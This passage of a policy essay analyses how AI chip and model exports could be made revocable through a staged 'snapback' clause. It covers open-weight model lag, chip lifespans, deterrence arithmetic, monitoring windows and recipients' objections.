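The last column assumes that the best open-weight models stay 8 points behind the best closed ones, the average gap Epoch AI found between January and May 2026. Open-weight models would overtake the recipient's copy once the frontier had risen by 4 points. From then on, the recipient could download a better model, so it would stay 8 points behind the frontier instead of falling 18 points behind.

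Estimates of this lag vary with the method. Epoch AI's main figure is four months, but Epoch counts a downloadable model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better. If the downloadable model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Even six months may be too short, because downloadable models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not release all their best models. For cyber capabilities, Epoch's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

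A country that only uses AI could therefore limit its setback to roughly half a year, provided it had enough chips to run the models it downloaded. Chinese developers could not fall back on downloadable models as easily, because they make many of the best ones themselves. Their models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. If they lost their chips and access to the American models they learn from, the downloadable models that other countries rely on would probably improve more slowly too.

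The illustration also assumes that the recipient cannot improve its copy, which may be wrong. DeepSeek's V3 model scored 133 in December 2024. By May 2025 the company had trained the same base model further to produce a version of R1 that scored 142, a gain of 9 points in five months, while the frontier's trend rose by 6. Epoch AI estimates the total training at 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for V3 and 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the later R1, so the improvement took about a fifth as much computing as the original model. A Chinese company can use about 760 H100s at one data centre without triggering the November 2026 rule, and at full speed those chips could do that much additional training in 11 days. Part of the gain came from teaching V3 to reason at length, which newer models already do, so they may have less room to improve.

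### Chips that grow old

Suppose each chip lasts four years and the recipient has bought the same number every year. If it can no longer buy replacements, it loses a quarter of its original stock each year and has no chips left after four years.

Four years is a reasonable estimate of how long a chip stays useful for the most demanding work. Epoch AI measured the time between the release of a chip design and the publication of the last leading model trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years across five modern designs, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. But a chip that is no longer good enough to train a leading model may still work well.

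Estimates of how long chips physically last vary widely. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the architect's claim to what looks like a paid interview and cites better evidence from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95 per cent of the chips in Titan's best-cooled section survived three years. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Chips in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are used intensively for five to six years and then for lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

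Different assumptions give very different rates of decline:

| Assumption | Left after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year life, equal purchases each year | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Four-year life, equal purchases each year | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Six-year life, equal purchases each year | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| No fixed life, 9% of chips fail each year | 91% | 83% | 75% | 69% |
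| Four-year life, computing power doubled every 7 months before the cut-off | 98% | 92% | 70% | 0% |

Tom's Hardware extrapolated the 9 per cent failure rate from the faults Meta recorded while training Llama 3. The rate may rise as chips age.

The last row is probably the most realistic for a country that has been investing heavily. Global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of January 2026. A recipient that grew at this rate would have bought most of its computing power recently, so it would lose very little in the first two years. The simple illustration therefore exaggerates how quickly a cut-off would reduce what a fast-growing AI industry can do.

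Market prices exaggerate how quickly chips lose their usefulness. Chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their value within three to four years, according to an analyst quoted by SpaceDaily. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers the price of the previous one. But those prices are set by buyers who can get the new chips. A recipient that can't buy them has good reason to keep its old ones running, as Russian airlines did with their leased aircraft.

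### When revocation serves each aim

Both illustrations favour revocation if the supplier wants to keep the recipient behind the leaders, but most of the effect comes from progress elsewhere. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year. A recipient's share of the total would then fall by 70 per cent even if none of its chips failed, and by 77 per cent if it lost a quarter of them. Revocation is therefore most useful to a supplier when the frontier is moving fast and the recipient can't download a newer model or buy from someone else.

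Neither illustration is very reassuring for a supplier that wants to keep the recipient below a fixed level of danger. The model the recipient keeps loses none of its abilities, and an ageing stock of chips can still train new models. A recipient with 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in under five days at full speed, or in under three weeks with only a quarter of them left.

The supplier would therefore have to stop well short of the danger level. Suppose the recipient could raise its model's score by 9 points through further training, as DeepSeek did, and had 90 days' notice, during which the frontier would rise by 3.5 points. The supplier would need a margin of 12 or 13 points, or about 11 months of progress at the current pace. This is a rough estimate, because the index measures general ability and a model could become dangerous in biology earlier or later than its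 score suggests. Still, a supplier that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably act too late.

### Threats, stockpiles and substitutes

Suppliers would rather prevent a breach than punish one. The threat of a cut-off deters a recipient only while it still expects something valuable from the supplier. In rough terms, the threat works if

*p* × *F* > *B*

where *B* is what the recipient would gain from the breach, *F* is how much better the supplier's future deliveries are than anything it could get elsewhere, and *p* is the chance that the supplier discovers the breach and carries out its threat.

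Suppose a contract provides ten deliveries worth 10 each, the recipient would gain 30 from a breach, and *p* is 50 per cent. At the start, the recipient risks an expected loss of 50, so it complies. After the fourth delivery, the expected loss is only 30 and the threat no longer deters a breach. If a rival supplier offers deliveries worth 6 each, the expected loss is 20 even at the start, so the threat never deters one. When a contract has a known end date, the threat always stops working at some point. This need not happen if the contract can keep renewing, because no delivery is known to be the last.

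*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) calls the refusal of future export licences the US government's strongest tool, because chips last only three to five years. The tool is weaker if chips last longer or if the recipient can buy extra chips before a cut-off. In the illustration with four-year chips and equal yearly purchases, a recipient with a year's warning could double its purchases that year and still have its normal number of chips a year after the cut-off, delaying the decline by a year.

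Recipients can also look for substitutes. *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, compares chips to generators rather than to an electricity company, because the manufacturer cannot control a generator once it is running and the owner can later replace it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relied on Nvidia chips at first, then moved most of their work to other chips without any government telling them to. But both had excellent alternatives, which Chinese developers do not yet have.

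*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the contest between dominant suppliers that use coercion and countries that prepare for it. A supplier's power over a country depends on how much worse off the country would be without its goods. Countries that expect coercion therefore subsidise alternatives at home, even if these are worse. In the simplest version of the model, every country ends up relying only on its own alternatives, and all of them are poorer than if nobody had used coercion or prepared for it.

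Buying even a little from other suppliers can greatly reduce the dominant supplier's power. Under a standard formula, if the dominant supplier cut off a country that spends a share *s* of its budget on other suppliers, the country's costs would be multiplied by *s*<sup>−1/(*e*−1)</sup>, where *e* measures how easily buyers can substitute one product for another. If *e* is 3, a country that buys 95 per cent from the dominant supplier would pay 4.5 times as much for the same result, while one that buys 85 per cent would pay 2.6 times as much. The formula assumes that the other suppliers can produce more at the same price. Chinese chipmakers currently can't, so American power over chips will probably last longer than the formula implies.

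The supplier benefits from preventing this diversification. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) notes that states controlling an economic chokepoint resist their customers' attempts to find other sources. A supplier can also strengthen its threat by closing off alternatives it controls. Tan points out that blocking Chinese buyers from renting chips makes conditional chip sales a stronger bargaining tool, because the buyers have fewer other ways to get computing power.

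Threats are less credible when carrying them out would hurt the supplier. The United States kept shipping fuel to India partly because it feared losing control of the fuel already there. Cutting China off today could cost American chipmakers a large market and deprive the US government of its share of the revenue from some sales there. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of magnets. According to Tan, it makes 93 per cent of the world's supply.

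A recipient must also believe that it will keep its access if it complies. Iran was still within the nuclear deal's limits when the United States cancelled most of the deal's benefits. If the United States uses chip licences to bargain over minerals, tariffs or votes at the United Nations, other governments may conclude that following the safety rules will not protect their access. They would then have less reason to comply and more reason to stockpile.

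### What an AI snapback clause would contain

These problems suggest that a workable clause would give access in stages and start with what the supplier can most easily withdraw:

| Stage | Access | How long each permission lasts | What the recipient could keep after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosted models | 30 days | Saved answers |
| 2 | Rented chips for running approved models | 30 days | The results of that work |
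| 3 | Rented chips for training, up to a limit | One training run, with monthly renewal | Weights it has copied, experience |
| 4 | Purchased chips with built-in licences | 30 days | Disabled chips, weights, experience |
| Outside the clause | Downloadable weights, chips without licences | No end date | Everything |

A recipient could move up a stage after, say, a year of clean inspections. Stage 4 would require chips with secure licences, which manufacturers do not yet sell.

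Two proposals are partial precedents for tying access to its risks. In March 2026 the press reported that American officials were considering chip licences that depended on how much computing power a company wanted, but the officials withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, was written with the earlier AI Diffusion Rule in mind. It proposed letting each company in certain countries import 200 H100s a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. The government could revoke the approval if the features turned out to be easy to defeat. That would limit later sales but would not recover chips that buyers already had.

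The limit in stage 3 should depend on how long a recipient could break the rules before losing access. If a dangerous model takes *T* operations to train, each chip performs *r* operations a second and the recipient has *w* seconds, the supplier should provide fewer than

*N* = *T* / (*r* × *w*)

chips. Suppose that monitors need 60 days to notice forbidden training, a panel needs 14 days to confirm it, and the current permission then has 30 days left. The recipient could train for 104 days. To prevent it from finishing a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, the supplier would have to stay below about 445 H100s. Weekly permissions would raise this limit only to about 570. If permissions stayed monthly but monitors noticed the training within a week, the supplier could safely offer about 900. Better monitoring would thus allow more generous access than shorter renewals would, at least with these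 numbers.

Both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a breach and who decides. Breaches could include training above the limit, refusing an inspection, moving chips without permission or giving access to a barred user. The agreement should specify who can complain and whether they keep this right if they leave, since a dispute over that question defeated the American attempt at snapback in 2020. A panel with members from each side and a neutral chair could have 14 days to decide. During that time the supplier could refuse to start new work but would have to let approved work continue.

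After a finding of breach, or if the panel missed its deadline, permissions would expire, as Iran's sanctions relief did. The parties should also approve and fund the inspectors for the full length of the agreement, so that nobody can block them later, as Russia and China blocked the UN's sanctions panel.

The penalty should match the breach. A country that slightly exceeded its training limit could drop back one stage for six months, while one that trained a weapons model would lose all access. A small penalty would be easier to impose early than the single drastic one available against Iran. Suppliers should give hospitals, universities and ministries separate permissions from the start, so that a breach by one does not cut off the rest.

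Finally, the supplier should not hand over anything dangerous that it can't take back, even as a reward for good behaviour. That includes weights and enough unsupervised computing power to produce them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider supplying a Gulf country with tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk if the main concern is keeping the most advanced AI development in the United States. More than about 400,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, would put a country's companies on course to build data centres on the scale of the leading companies'. They also suggest joint ventures with American companies, so that someone subject to American law would be responsible for the chips.

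### The recipient's objection

A government might reasonably refuse these terms. Its hospitals and banks would depend on monthly permissions that a foreign power could decline to renew. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, adds that foreign-owned infrastructure can expose a country to other countries' wars. When attacks hit large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, the outages spread to banking, transport and logistics in countries that had no part in the conflict.

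Stauffacher also warns against repeating the bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries accepted limits in return for peaceful technology. Many developing countries think they received too little. Stauffacher argues that an AI agreement will be credible only if access is "real, funded, and early". Providing such access seems to conflict with holding back whatever a supplier can't recall.

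The conflict is limited because recipients do not need the most dangerous models for most purposes. Stauffacher argues that adapting open models to local languages, farming and health care provides most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost of training new ones. Suppliers could give recipients permanent copies of models well below the danger level and enough chips to run them, and apply the snapback clause only to stronger models. A country that lost access would have to use older models but could keep its public services running.

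The agreement could also restrict the supplier by forbidding it to withdraw access over trade or foreign policy, requiring a year's notice for any withdrawal without a breach, and making it deposit money that the recipient would receive after an improper cut-off. If the panel found no breach, the recipient would get back the time it had lost. Clayton and colleagues give suppliers a selfish reason to accept such limits. In their model, a dominant country that commits to using less coercion gains power overall, because others have less reason to leave its network. Their main example is financial services, which become more useful as more people use them. The result may be weaker for chips, though software written for one company's chips has a similar effect.

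A second supplier would be the best protection against arbitrary withdrawal, but it could also keep supplying a recipient that had broken the rules. To prevent this, suppliers could agree to refuse a country only after the panel had found it in breach. If one supplier cut off a country without such a finding, the others would be free to supply it.

Such a pact would need both China and the United States. According to the law firm Steptoe, most critics of the AI Diffusion Rule thought its restrictions would push undecided countries towards other partners. An agreement among American allies alone could do the same. Chinese developers would also have to stop publishing the weights of models above the agreed level, since a country expelled from the agreement could otherwise download such a model the same day.
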